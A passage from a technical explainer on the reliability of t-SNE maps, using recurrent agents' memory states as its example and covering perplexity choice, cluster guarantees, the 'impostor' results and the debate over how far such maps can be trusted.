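At a perplexity of 2, each state is noticeably attracted to only a handful of others. These attractions link the states into small clumps, and unlinked clumps only repel each other, so a single cluster can split into many pieces. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) shows this in cells from mouse embryos and mouse mammary tissue, where a small perplexity produced many spurious sub-clusters.

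At high perplexity, states from different clusters begin to attract one another and small clusters merge with their surroundings. At a perplexity of $n-1$ or more, the curves become infinitely wide and every affinity is equal, so the best possible map is a single point, as Li and Mossel proved for equidistant points. Cao and Wang (2017) report in *Automatic Selection of t-SNE Perplexity* that in practice the algorithm usually stops at a featureless blob.

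The final KL divergence, which t-SNE minimises, doesn't show which perplexity is best. Cao and Wang point out that it typically falls as the perplexity rises, because more even affinities leave less structure for the map to reproduce. It can be used to compare runs at the same perplexity, but across perplexities it would nearly always favour the higher one, even if the resulting map were a shapeless blob.

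### The examples behind the standard warnings

Many of the usual warnings about t-SNE come from *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016), an interactive article that applies the algorithm to small artificial data sets. The true arrangement of each data set is known, so any discrepancy in the map is an error. The article shows most examples at several perplexities between 2 and 100.

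Wattenberg and colleagues' first data set consists of two well-separated clusters on a plane, so a perfect map would copy it. Maps made with perplexities from 5 to 50 show both clusters, though their shapes vary a good deal. At a perplexity of 2, local variations dominate, and at 100 the clusters merge. The perplexity should be smaller than the number of points, and Wattenberg and colleagues corrected the article after van der Maaten told them that some of their settings were too high. They also stopped four runs after 10 to 120 steps instead of the full 5,000, and got pinched, almost one-dimensional clusters.

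In the second example, one cluster is ten times as spread out as the other, but they look about the same size on the maps. t-SNE evens out the difference by giving states in the loose cluster wide curves and states in the tight cluster narrow ones.

The third example has three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the clusters look equally far apart. At a perplexity of 50 the map shows the distances well, and at 100 it still does but makes one cluster look much too small. A perplexity of 50 doesn't reliably show distances, however. When Wattenberg and colleagues increased each cluster to 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result.

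The best-known figure maps 500 points of pure noise, drawn from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, about as many as the Doom agent's memory vector has. At a perplexity of 2, the map shows dramatic clusters that are not in the data. At 30, the points are spread almost evenly, which is a fair picture because points in such a cloud lie roughly on the surface of a sphere, with similar gaps between them.

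In another example, an elongated cloud in 50 dimensions looks elongated on the map only if the perplexity is high enough. Another has two parallel lines of 75 points each. The map shows two lines at suitable perplexities, but they bend slightly outwards because t-SNE magnifies the middle of each line, which is more crowded than the ends.

The last group of examples is about topology, such as whether one set surrounds another. In one example, two clouds of 75 points share a centre in 50 dimensions, and one is 50 times tighter than the other. At a perplexity of 30, the map correctly places the tight cloud inside the loose one but draws it much too large. At 50, the loose cloud becomes a ring, which is easy to mistake for a one-dimensional loop in the data. Two linked rings in three dimensions appear as separate loops at low perplexities and as connected at high ones. A trefoil knot is a single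 closed curve, but at a perplexity of 2, only two of five runs show it as a circle, and the other three introduce artificial breaks. At 50, all five runs look the same.

People often cite the article for the claim that t-SNE finds clusters in noise. The figure shows such clusters at a perplexity of 2, which is well below the usual range, but not at 30. At ordinary settings, the errors are in the sizes and shapes of groups and the distances between them. A reader who sees several separate groups on a map of an agent's memory therefore has less reason to suspect that they came from noise at a perplexity of 30 than at 2, but still can't infer anything from their sizes.

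### Scoring the neighbourhoods without drawing a map

In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) examine perplexity separately from the rest of t-SNE. They treat the affinities as a network that links each point to its neighbours, and drop the weakest links, which together carry 10% of the total weight. They then compare the network with known labels, such as each point's cluster.

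Each point gets two scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the point's link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall measures whether the point is linked to the rest of its class. The strict version of recall requires a direct link to every other member, while the lenient version requires only a path through members of the same class. A setting $\alpha$ mixes the strict and lenient versions, with 1 for fully strict and 0 for fully lenient.

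They recreated the Wattenberg example with three separate clusters of 50 points and scored perplexities from 2 to 149:

| Perplexity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | very low in both versions |
| 5 | 1.0 | lenient recall reaches 1.0 |
| 37 | 1.0 | strict recall is 0.68 |
| 68 | 1.0 | strict recall reaches 1.0 |
| 80 | 0.92 | both versions stay at 1.0 |
| 149 | 0.37 | both versions stay at 1.0 |

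For these 150 points, the best perplexity is therefore 5 if a cluster only has to stay in one piece, and 68 if all its members have to be direct neighbours. At a perplexity of 2, precision is perfect even though the map breaks each cluster into many fragments, so checking only for mixed neighbourhoods would miss the problem. At 149, which is $n-1$, all affinities are equal. Each point shares its cluster with 49 of the 149 other points, so the expected precision is about 0.33, close to the measured 0.37.

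The optimum of 68 depends on the 10% cut. A point that shares its cluster with 49 others can have a perplexity of at most 49 if all its affinity stays within the cluster. At a perplexity of 68, at least 7% of its affinity must go to other clusters. Precision is still 1.0 only because the cut removes those links, so a cut that removed fewer links would have given a lower optimum.

### Brief and long phases in the same recording

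The same limit is a problem for recordings of agents, because phases of behaviour differ greatly in length. Suppose a recording has 10,000 memory states, including 5,000 from exploring corridors and 20 from opening a door. Suppose also that each phase really is a cluster.

A door state has 19 companions, so its perplexity cannot exceed 19 while all its affinity stays within the phase. If the researcher has chosen 30, t-SNE widens the curve until enough affinity falls on other states. If $\varepsilon$ is the share that goes to $m$ states outside the phase, the perplexity satisfies

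$$\ln \text{Perp} \le -\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\ln 19 + \varepsilon \ln m$$

This gives the smallest possible $\varepsilon$, which is reached when the affinity is even within each set. The Barnes-Hut program keeps 90 neighbours at this perplexity, and $m = 71$ of them are outside the phase, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 10%. At a perplexity of 100, with 300 neighbours, the minimum is 37%. More than a third of the pull on a door state then comes from the nearest states outside the phase, even if they belong to a completely different situation.

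No single perplexity is safe for both phases. Lowering it to 10 keeps nearly all of the door states' affinity within their own group, but it also gives each corridor state only about ten effective neighbours among the 4,999 other corridor states, or 0.2% of its phase. This makes the exploration cluster more likely to split, and a reader might then see several exploration strategies where the agent has one.

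Van der Hoorn and colleagues ran into this conflict when they mapped 19,029 real nerve fibres in the brain, each described by 40 numbers and labelled as one of eight bundles. At the default perplexity of 30, the bundles appeared in several pieces. An automatic search for the best overall balance of precision and lenient recall gave a perplexity of 606. One bundle was still not fully connected at that value and needed 1,331, or 4,609 with a stricter mix of the two kinds of recall. At both of these higher values, especially 4,609, three other bundles were no longer clearly separated. The researchers concluded that understanding the different bundles takes different perplexities.

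Crecchi, de Bodt and colleagues (2020), in *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE*, avoid having to choose a perplexity by combining neighbourhoods of many sizes, and train a neural network to place the points. On several data sets, their maps preserved neighbours about as well as ordinary parametric t-SNE did with its best perplexity. For an agent's memory, this method removes one arbitrary choice, but the larger neighbourhoods can still obscure a brief phase.

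### Advice on choosing a value

Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended perplexities between 5 and 50 and considered the results fairly robust within that range. Most programs now default to 30. Jeong and Wu know of no theory behind the recommendation, and *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) states that there is no principled way to find the best value.

Kobak and Berens proposed in 2019 that the perplexity should depend on the size of the data set. When 1% of the number of points is well above 30, they combine a perplexity of that size with a perplexity of 30. The smaller value preserves close neighbours and the larger one draws related groups together. They also start the dots from a PCA layout and use a higher learning rate, which moves the dots in larger steps. For data sets well over 100,000 points, a perplexity of 1% takes too long to compute, so they keep it at 30 and get the overall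 layout from a smaller sample.

Kobak and Berens tested this on 23,822 cells from the mouse cortex. Perplexities of 20, 50 and 80 gave similar maps, in line with the original claim of robustness. A perplexity of 238, or 1% of the number of cells, pulled related cell types together but lost fine detail. In a data set of 27,499 retinal cells, the method also misplaced a few rare and very distinct types, putting them in the middle of the map among cells they had little in common with. They attribute this partly to the large perplexity, which makes a rare type attract unrelated cells. A brief or rare but important situation in an agent's recording could be misplaced in the same way.

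Kobak's more recent advice puts less weight on a fixed rule. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used the default perplexity of 30 and a PCA start for every t-SNE map in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review that Kobak co-led. One of those maps shows the same mouse cortex cells. They compare perplexity to the focus of a microscope and recommend trying several values, because each can bring out different structure. They advise usually leaving settings that only control the optimisation at their defaults. They also ask researchers to report the values they tried, and suggest including the additional maps as supplementary material.

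Other authors have tried to automate the choice. Cao and Wang add a penalty to the cost and look for the perplexity that minimises

$$S = 2C + \ln(n)\,\frac{\text{Perp}}{n}$$

For 10,000 memory states, the criterion's penalty is about 0.03 at a perplexity of 30 and 0.92 at 1,000. The criterion was compared with the preferences of experienced t-SNE users, eight for each of three data sets, who repeatedly chose the better of two maps. Half of them could also see the true classes as colours. For 1,797 handwritten digits, the criterion gave a perplexity of 128, close to what the users liked best. This shows that the criterion reproduces experienced users' preferences, which may not be the same as accuracy.

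*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* scores each dot by how abruptly it would move if its data changed slightly. As the perplexity rises, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off, and the paper recommends a perplexity near the point where they start to level off. *Efficient and Robust Bayesian Selection of Hyperparameters in Dimension Reduction for Visualization* (2023) found that the best perplexity for data with clusters of unequal size was 16% of the sample size.

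These recommendations differ widely. For a recording of 10,000 states, the default perplexity is 30, Kobak and Berens would combine 30 with 100, and a share of 16% would mean 1,600. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 133 papers, lists poor settings among the causes of unreliable conclusions from such maps. But without agreement on good settings, a reader can't tell from the perplexity alone whether a paper's setting is poor.

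### Tuning until the expected groups appear

Researchers often choose the perplexity whose map looks right. *Impact of model parameter degeneracy on leptonic radiation models* (2025), an astrophysics paper, compared perplexities of 10, 30 and 80 and kept 30 because it arranged the parameter sets "as we intended". The correct solution was known, and the map was supposed to place similar solutions beside it. *J-PLUS* (2026), a search for unusual objects in a sky survey, tuned the perplexity so that objects with similar known classifications would group together. It also used the objects' measured spectra to confirm or reject a classification, so the map was not the only evidence.

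The same procedure is riskier with an agent. If a researcher tries ten perplexities and prints the map on which the dots group best by the agent's current goal, the grouping is partly a result of the selection, so it is no longer independent evidence that the memory is organised by goal. The scores of van der Hoorn and colleagues need the labels, so they have the same limitation when a researcher uses them to pick a perplexity. They are more informative when they are low. If no perplexity gives good precision and recall for the goals, the goals do not form clean neighbourhoods in the memory under the chosen distance, and a better map won't help.

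### Distance, scaling and the choice of vector

All of this assumes that the distances between memory states are meaningful, and several choices affect them before perplexity comes into play.

**The distance measure** is usually Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. The main alternative is cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The two measures can disagree about which of two states is nearer to a third. For example, the memory state (0.1, 0.1) is nearer to (0.1, −0.1) than to (0.9, 0.9) by Euclidean distance (0.2 against 1.13), but nearer to (0.9, 0.9) by cosine distance (0 against 1).

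If every vector has length 1, Euclidean and cosine distance produce the same neighbours, because the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance. De Bodt and colleagues scaled the vectors for their map of Wikipedia paragraphs to length 1 for this reason. For an agent's memory, both this scaling and cosine distance discard the vector's length, which the policy may use. In the Doom agent's final layer, doubling $h_t$ doubles the contribution of $Wh_t$ to the differences between scores, which can turn a slight preference for one movement into a strong one.

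**The scaling of individual units** determines how much each number in the memory counts. Multiplying the whole vector by 10 has no effect, because t-SNE then finds widths ten times as large and the affinities stay the same. Rescaling some units more than others does change the affinities. If one unit has a standard deviation of 0.5 and another 0.01, the first contributes on average 2,500 times as much to the squared distance. Standardising, which divides each unit by its standard deviation, makes them count equally. This may reveal a small but decisive signal or inflate a unit that carries only noise. The recording alone doesn't show which has happened, because a unit's spread doesn't measure how strongly the later layers react to it.

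**The choice of vector** can have an even larger effect. In a standard LSTM, each number in the output vector is the hyperbolic tangent of the corresponding cell value, multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent levels off near 1, so if a cell unit counts steps and rises from 5 to 20, its output changes by less than 0.0001 even with the gate fully open. A map of the cell vectors could sort the dots mainly by this counter, while a map of the output vectors would hardly show it. Joining the two vectors does not avoid the choice, since the unit with the largest range still dominates. In a network with several recurrent layers, such as the stacked agent in the I-maze, each layer can also give a different map.

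**The number of states** changes what a given perplexity means. With 100,000 states, a perplexity of 30 covers 0.03% of the recording. If the researcher maps a random sample of 3,000, the same setting covers 1%, so each state's neighbourhood includes much more of the agent's behaviour. Two maps of the same agent at a perplexity of 30 are therefore not directly comparable if one has many more dots. *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* gives related mathematical results for ever larger data sets. They require the perplexity to grow with the number of points $n$, faster than $\log n$ but more slowly than $n$, so they do not cover a constant perplexity.

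Sampling also thins out rare situations. If a phase accounts for 200 of 100,000 states, a random sample of 3,000 will include about six of them, too few to form a cluster at any of the usual perplexities. One remedy is to favour unusual points when sampling. *Efficient and Robust Bayesian Selection of Hyperparameters* compared random sampling with leverage-score sampling, which favours points that stand out from the main directions of variation. With a third of the data, both methods gave similar results, but the quality scores varied less with leverage-score sampling. Researchers can also keep every state from a rare phase and sample only from the common ones, as long as they explain in the caption that the number of dots no longer reflects how often each situation occurred.

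## What a visible group shows about clusters

The best-known mathematical guarantees for t-SNE are that if an agent's memory states form clusters of a certain kind, the map will show them. Other data could still produce the same map, and clusters of another kind could stay hidden. Readers usually conclude that the memory states form two clusters when they see two separate patches, and that they don't when they see a single blob, but these guarantees alone don't justify either conclusion.

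### When the map is certain to show clusters

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed the early exaggeration phase, writing $\alpha$ for the exaggeration factor. They proved that the dots of a cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball if three conditions hold:

- Every pair of states in the cluster has an affinity of at least $1/(10nm)$, where $n$ is the number of states in the recording and $m$ the number in the cluster. This is a tenth of what the pair would have if each state divided its affinity evenly among the members of its cluster.
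- The factor $\alpha$ and the step size $h$ suit each other. For each state, $\alpha h$ times its total affinity with the rest of its cluster must lie between 0.01 and 0.9.
- The dots start close together, in a square with sides of 0.02.

The more affinity the states have with states outside the cluster, the larger the ball can be. The proof covers one cluster at a time, so it does not rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely when the dots start at random positions, but they did not prove that it is.

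Arora, Hu and Kothari, in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that t-SNE keeps clusters apart on the map if they are round and well separated in the original data. A cluster is visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside the cluster. It is round if there is a squared distance $b$ such that every state in the cluster has at least 51% of the cluster within $b$, and no two of the cluster's states are closer than $b/(1+\gamma)$. Two clusters are well separated if the squared distance between any state in one and any state in the other is at least $(1+\gamma \ln n)$ times the larger of their two values of $b$, where $n$ is the number of states. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 states, the minimum squared distance is $0.91b$ within a cluster and 1.92 times the larger $b$ between clusters. If the data set is large enough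 and the settings are suitable, all such clusters are visible at the end of early exaggeration with a probability of at least 99%.

Clusters can be quite close together and still appear as separate groups. For round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ standard deviations apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, although each cloud has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$ standard deviations. For a memory of 128 units, the separation is 3.4 and the radius is 11.3. Arora and colleagues also proved a partial result for two clouds with the same centre. If one is between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, nearly all of the tighter cloud becomes visible as a group.

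However, the settings in the proof differ greatly from the usual ones. For two clusters among 10,000 states, $\alpha$ would have to be well above 3,700 and well below 10,000, whereas most programs use 12. The number of clusters must be much smaller than $n^{1/5}$, which is only 6.3 for 10,000 states. Each cluster must also be at least a tenth of the average size, which would rule out the 20-state door-opening phase from the earlier example. Linderman and Steinerberger give conditions closer to practice, and estimate that the usual settings satisfy the second one for up to about 20,000 points.

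The first condition is harder to meet. A cluster of $m$ states has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. At a perplexity of 30, the Barnes-Hut program lists 90 neighbours for each state, so its lists cover at most $90m$ of those pairs. If $m$ is larger than 181, some pairs have zero affinity and the cluster fails the condition, however well separated it is. In a corridor phase of 5,000 states, at least 96% of the pairs would have zero affinity.

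Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked the conditions on data known to contain clusters. In a standard test set of two interlocking crescents, 92% of the pairs within a cluster had too little affinity to meet the condition in Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem, because points at opposite ends of a crescent are not neighbours. The figure was 48% for a set of handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues also tested the conditions of Arora and colleagues with values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, and no data set met the separation requirement at any value they tried.

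The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so t-SNE can still work on data that violate them, as it does when it separates handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues showed that the theorems seldom explain why a particular map succeeded. An agent's memory probably violates the conditions too, because a memory that changes gradually as the agent moves would form long, curved clusters rather than round ones.

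Both guarantees also cover only the early exaggeration phase, after which the dots spread out again. Li and Mossel tested whether the separation survives. They drew 1,000 points from a sphere in 20 dimensions and kept only points from two opposite caps. The finished map showed the caps as two separate groups, but the positions inside each group were almost unrelated to which points were originally neighbours. Looking for sub-strategies inside the clusters of such a map would therefore be a mistake, even though the two clusters are real.

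### The same map from strong and weak clusters

t-SNE can show real clusters and still give a false impression of how distinct they are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, traced this to a simple property of the affinities. Suppose we add the same constant $C$ to the squared distance between every pair of memory states. The affinity of state $j$ for state $i$ becomes

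$$\frac{e^{-(\|x_i-x_j\|^2+C)/(2\sigma_i^2)}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(\|x_i-x_k\|^2+C)/(2\sigma_i^2)}} = p_{j|i}$$

The factor $e^{-C/(2\sigma_i^2)}$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. This is true for any width, so the perplexity search also gives the same $\sigma_i$ as before. t-SNE therefore starts with identical affinities and produces the same map from the same starting positions.

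The effect on the clusters can be large. A common measure of how well separated clusters are is the silhouette score. For each state, let $a$ be its average distance to the other states in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The state's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of the whole clustering is the average over all states. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the clusters are hardly separated.

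In an example with two clusters, the squared distance is 1 between states in the same cluster and 4 between states in different clusters. The distances are 1 and 2, so the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, which makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.20. A state in the other cluster is now only 1.5% farther away than one in the same cluster, instead of twice as far, and the silhouette score falls to about 0.015. The t-SNE map is the same in both cases, including the gap between the groups.

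Bergam and colleagues proved that this is possible for any clustered data set. For any chosen fraction of its silhouette score, down to almost zero, there is another data set with the same number of points that has that lower score and exactly the same possible final t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 could have come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

They also built such an "impostor" for a real data set of 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances, added 1 to each, and computed a set of points with the new distances. The t-SNE maps of the impostor and the original are hard to tell apart. The clusters stand out clearly in a table of the original distances, but the impostor's distances are all nearly equal.

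The groups in these examples have some basis in the data. Adding the same constant to two distances never changes which is larger, so every state keeps the same nearest neighbours in the same order. The two sets in the worked example are still clusters in the sense that their members are closer to one another than to the rest. A visible group can therefore be good evidence of which states are nearest to each other, but the white space around it doesn't show how much closer they are to each other than to other states.

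In other cases the visible boundary is misleading. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. People with ancestry from several populations may appear inside one group on a t-SNE map instead of between the groups, which makes the populations look more separate than they are. They also mapped 20,300 cells from brain tissue grown in the laboratory for up to 120 days. The cells form a continuous path of development, but t-SNE emphasised individual groups and did not show the path. Similarly, if an agent's memory moved smoothly from searching for a goal to approaching it, a map might show two modes with a gap between them.

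### Nearly identical data and different maps

A second theorem by Bergam and colleagues concerns data whose distances are all nearly equal. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce with the same number of points and the same perplexity, there are two data sets, one for each map, whose corresponding distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. This follows from the same property, because adding a large constant to all squared distances and then shrinking the result makes the distances in any data set as close to equal as desired without changing the map.

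They demonstrated this with 200 points that were originally all the same distance apart. By changing the squared distances by at most 1%, they obtained very different maps. They calculated these changes to produce the maps they wanted, and random changes would not produce a chosen picture. But the example shows that t-SNE can turn tiny differences into clear groups. Li and Mossel point out that when all points are nearly the same distance apart, a low perplexity forces the algorithm to use very narrow curves, which magnify minor differences in distance.

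### Whether this can happen in a memory of 128 units

The theorems allow the points to occupy up to $n-1$ dimensions, or 9,999 for a recording of 10,000 states. Adding a constant to all squared distances requires all $n-1$, because it spreads the points further in each of $n-1$ perpendicular directions. A memory with 128 units has only 128 directions, so an exact impostor with 10,000 points cannot be a recording of such a memory.

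The instability theorem runs into the same limit. The squared distances between $n$ points in $d$ dimensions cannot all be close to their average. Their typical (root-mean-square) deviation from it, as a share of the average, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1-d}{nd}}$$

For 10,000 states and 128 units, this is 8.8%. Even for 200 states it is 5.3%, so nobody could reproduce the demonstration with 1% changes in this memory. This proof of instability therefore does not apply to the maps, though they may still be unstable for other reasons.

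A weaker version of the problem carries over. Li and Mossel use the fact that the number of points that can be nearly the same distance apart grows exponentially with a power of the dimension $d$. Independent variation in many memory units has much the same effect as adding a constant.

Suppose that two of the 128 units separate two situations. Each situation produces a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres are 6 apart. In these two units, the average squared distance is 4 within a cloud and 40 between clouds, and the silhouette score is about 0.7. If the other 126 units vary independently, also with a standard deviation of 1, they add about 252 to every squared distance, raising the averages to 256 and 292. The silhouette score of the full vectors drops to about 0.06.

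The addition varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 32, almost as large as the gap of 36 between the averages, so some neighbours in the full space come from the wrong cloud. Most still come from the right one, so a map should show two groups. A 128-unit memory can thus produce two clear groups on a map while the silhouette score of the recorded vectors is close to zero.

Whether that map is misleading depends on what the reader wants to know. The two situations are distinct, since almost no states lie on the wrong side of the midpoint between the centres. Anyone who knew which two units to look at would see a wide gap. The t-SNE map shows this difference, which the distances across all units obscure.

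This is the main argument in t-SNE's defence, and Bergam and colleagues accept that it may be right. They mapped two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the map still showed two groups. Methods that try to reproduce the distances have trouble with such data. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each described by 768 numbers. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve all distances, gave a fuzzy picture without useful structure, whereas t-SNE showed groups for topics such as mathematics and video games.

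The argument is weaker in one respect for an agent's memory. Gene measurements contain random error, so a method that ignores it helps the biologist. A recorded memory state has no measurement error, because the program copies it directly from the network. The network computed the variation in the other 126 units, which could be a trace of earlier observations, for example. That variation may be irrelevant to the agent's actions or essential to them, and t-SNE treats it the same way in both cases.

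Reducing the vectors to fewer dimensions with PCA before running t-SNE does not remove the problem. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. With PCA, adding a constant no longer produced identical maps, but data sets with very different silhouette scores still produced maps that looked similar.

### Clusters that the map does not show

A map without clear groups is weak evidence that there are no clusters. In the most dramatic example from Bergam and colleagues, t-SNE shows two clean groups for 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions. When a single point is added at the average position of all the others, the two groups disappear, though a PCA plot hardly changes. Bergam and colleagues found the same effect with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

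This happens because in many dimensions the centre is closer to nearly every point than the points are to one another. If each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, the squared distance between two points in the same cloud is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each point to the centre is only about 2,000. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. At a perplexity of 30, it receives a little over half of each point's affinity if the gap between the clouds is small compared with 2,000. To reach 30 effective neighbours with the remaining affinity, t-SNE has to use a much wider curve. This weights the other 399 points more evenly, whichever cloud they belong to, so the difference between the clouds has little influence on the map.

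Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can lose all the cluster structure at a perplexity of 1, because all the affinity goes to the added point. A data set with two clusters and a silhouette score of 0.42 then has exactly the same affinities as one in which all points are equally far apart, so no feature of the map can distinguish the two data sets.

A memory recording is more vulnerable to such a point when its states vary in more directions. If 10,000 recorded states vary equally in only ten directions, hundreds of them are typically closer to a given state than the centre is, so one additional point at the centre makes little difference. If they vary independently in all 128 directions, the centre is closer to most states than any other recorded state is. A researcher can test for this by removing the most central states and redrawing the map.

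The effect also occurs in real data. Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC news articles, which a language model had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points between the topics halved the map's silhouette score for the five topics. The groups were not harmed when 1,100 points were added far from the articles, a result that relates to a separate theorem about how t-SNE displays outliers.

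Yang and colleagues found that t-SNE can also fail to show clusters in data that nobody has tampered with. They collected five data sets with between 58,000 and 11 million points, including sensor readings from a space shuttle and measurements of individual cells. To check that clusters were present, they sorted the table of affinities by cluster and confirmed that the high values mostly fell within clusters. t-SNE nevertheless drew three as diamonds full of small fragments, one as a ball and one as a tangle.

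Yang and colleagues then tried to repair the maps of the three smallest sets by varying the perplexity from 10 to 150, changing the shape of the curve that t-SNE uses on the plane, and using two other optimisation programs. None of this revealed the main clusters. One of the programs reached a lower loss than standard t-SNE on all three sets, but its maps were no better. Stochastic cluster embedding, a method that minimises a different quantity, showed the clusters clearly even though its maps had a higher t-SNE loss. So in these cases the main problem was the quantity t-SNE minimises, and a more thorough search for the minimum would not have helped.

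However, a perplexity of 150 is only 0.26% of the smallest data set, well below the 1% that Kobak and Berens recommend for the overall layout. Some of the maps might have improved with a much higher perplexity or with permanent exaggeration. But few researchers who map an agent's memory try those settings either, so they could miss the same clusters.

In the I-maze example too, if t-SNE missed a real separation between the two goals that share a group, that would directly affect the conclusion about two sub-policies. An exaggerated gap between the two visible groups would matter less.

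### The dispute over using the maps for exploration

Biologists have argued about these problems at length because so many of their papers include t-SNE and UMAP maps of single cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, call the maps "counter-productive for exploratory" analysis. In the data sets they tested, on average fewer than 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data were also among its 30 nearest on the map. PCA, which they applied first, caused some of this loss, but the step from the PCA vectors to the plane caused more.

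They also trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, to show how little a convincing picture proves. Cells of the same type still formed groups inside the elephant. The elephant map did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE is not designed to preserve. When they predicted each cell's type from its neighbours on the map, the predictions were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time with the elephant and a PCA plot. The t-SNE and UMAP predictions were this accurate even though none of the maps kept as many as 40% of a cell's exact nearest neighbours.

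The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

They also found that the silhouette score of the cell types was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. Bergam and colleagues would describe this as exaggeration. Lause and colleagues see it as a sign that the original distances are dominated by the effects of high dimension and may not be worth preserving. Which description is better depends on whether the variation that hides the clusters is noise, and the scores alone can't show that. In either case, a silhouette score calculated from the positions of the dots does not measure how well separated the memory states are.

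The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Neither recommends measuring anything on the map, and both want researchers to check what they see against the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, who defend the maps, advise against using a two-dimensional map to support definitive statements about the data. They see it as a way to find things nobody thought to look for, such as a cluster of retracted papers that some of them came across on a map of research abstracts. They also point out that clustering algorithms require subjective choices but have attracted less criticism.

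Researchers still disagree about whether the map is a good place to start. Chari and Pachter argue that a researcher who explores data with t-SNE can't tell whether a pattern comes from the data or from the quirks of the method.

A false lead wastes less time in research on agents than in biology. A researcher who suspects that two groups of memory states represent two strategies can test this by training a decoder or changing the memory state in a simulator, often on the same day, while a biologist may need months of laboratory work. That makes it more reasonable to use the map as a source of ideas. But the map is less useful for this when researchers colour the dots by a variable they chose in advance, such as the current goal, and look only for agreement. The I-maze map was more useful because the pairing of the goals was unexpected and worth testing.

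## What distances, sizes and isolated points show

A t-SNE map gives little support for conclusions based on the distances between groups, their sizes or a lack of isolated points, even if every visible group is a real cluster. For example, readers may conclude that two strategies are related because their groups are adjacent, that one behaviour is more varied than another because its group is larger, or that the agent had no unusual memory states because no dot stands apart.

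### Adjacent groups

Suppose an agent has three strategies, A, B and C, and the memory states of each form a large, tight cluster. B is 10 units away from A, and C is 100 units away. If the widths $\sigma$ are about 1, A's affinities with B and C are both practically zero, so nothing pulls A closer to B than to C. With a random start, the map may well place A next to C, with B on the far edge. A PCA start makes the right order more likely, but the cost function does little to correct a wrong one.

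The closeness of two clusters on a map means more when some states in one have states in the other among their 90 nearest neighbours, because those links pull the clusters together. A researcher can count the links in the table of affinities, but a reader can't tell from the picture whether there are any.

Some data cannot be laid out accurately on a flat map. Li and Mossel mapped 1,000 points in ten clusters, each equally far from the other nine. t-SNE separates such clusters well, but ten groups on a plane cannot all be the same distance apart, so some pairs have to be adjacent. In a map of an agent's memory, a reader would take adjacent clusters for related strategies, even though all ten are equally unrelated.

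Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, tested how well people judge distances on such plots. Sixty participants looked at maps of eight small data sets, made with twelve methods. One cluster was red and the other points were grey, and participants selected the cluster that looked nearest to the red one. The correct answer was the cluster with the smallest average distance to the red one in the original data.

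UMAP had the highest precision: 44% of the points participants selected belonged to the correct cluster, against 39% for PCA. PCA did better on recall, the share of the correct cluster that participants selected (74% against 54%). Average precision over all twelve methods was 32%, compared with 69% when participants only had to find the clusters. Xia and colleagues had expected methods that preserve large distances to do better at this task, but their results did not support that.

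A researcher can compute the average distance between the memory states of two strategies from the original vectors, without a t-SNE map.

### Large groups

The size of a group is just as poor a guide to how much the memory varies. In the example by Wattenberg and colleagues, a cluster ten times as spread out as another looked about the same size. If a cluster is far from everything else and has more states than the program's neighbour lists can hold, its spread has no effect on the map, because the widths grow in proportion to the spread and leave the affinities unchanged. The memory states for one behaviour could therefore vary a hundred times as much as those for another and still occupy the same area.

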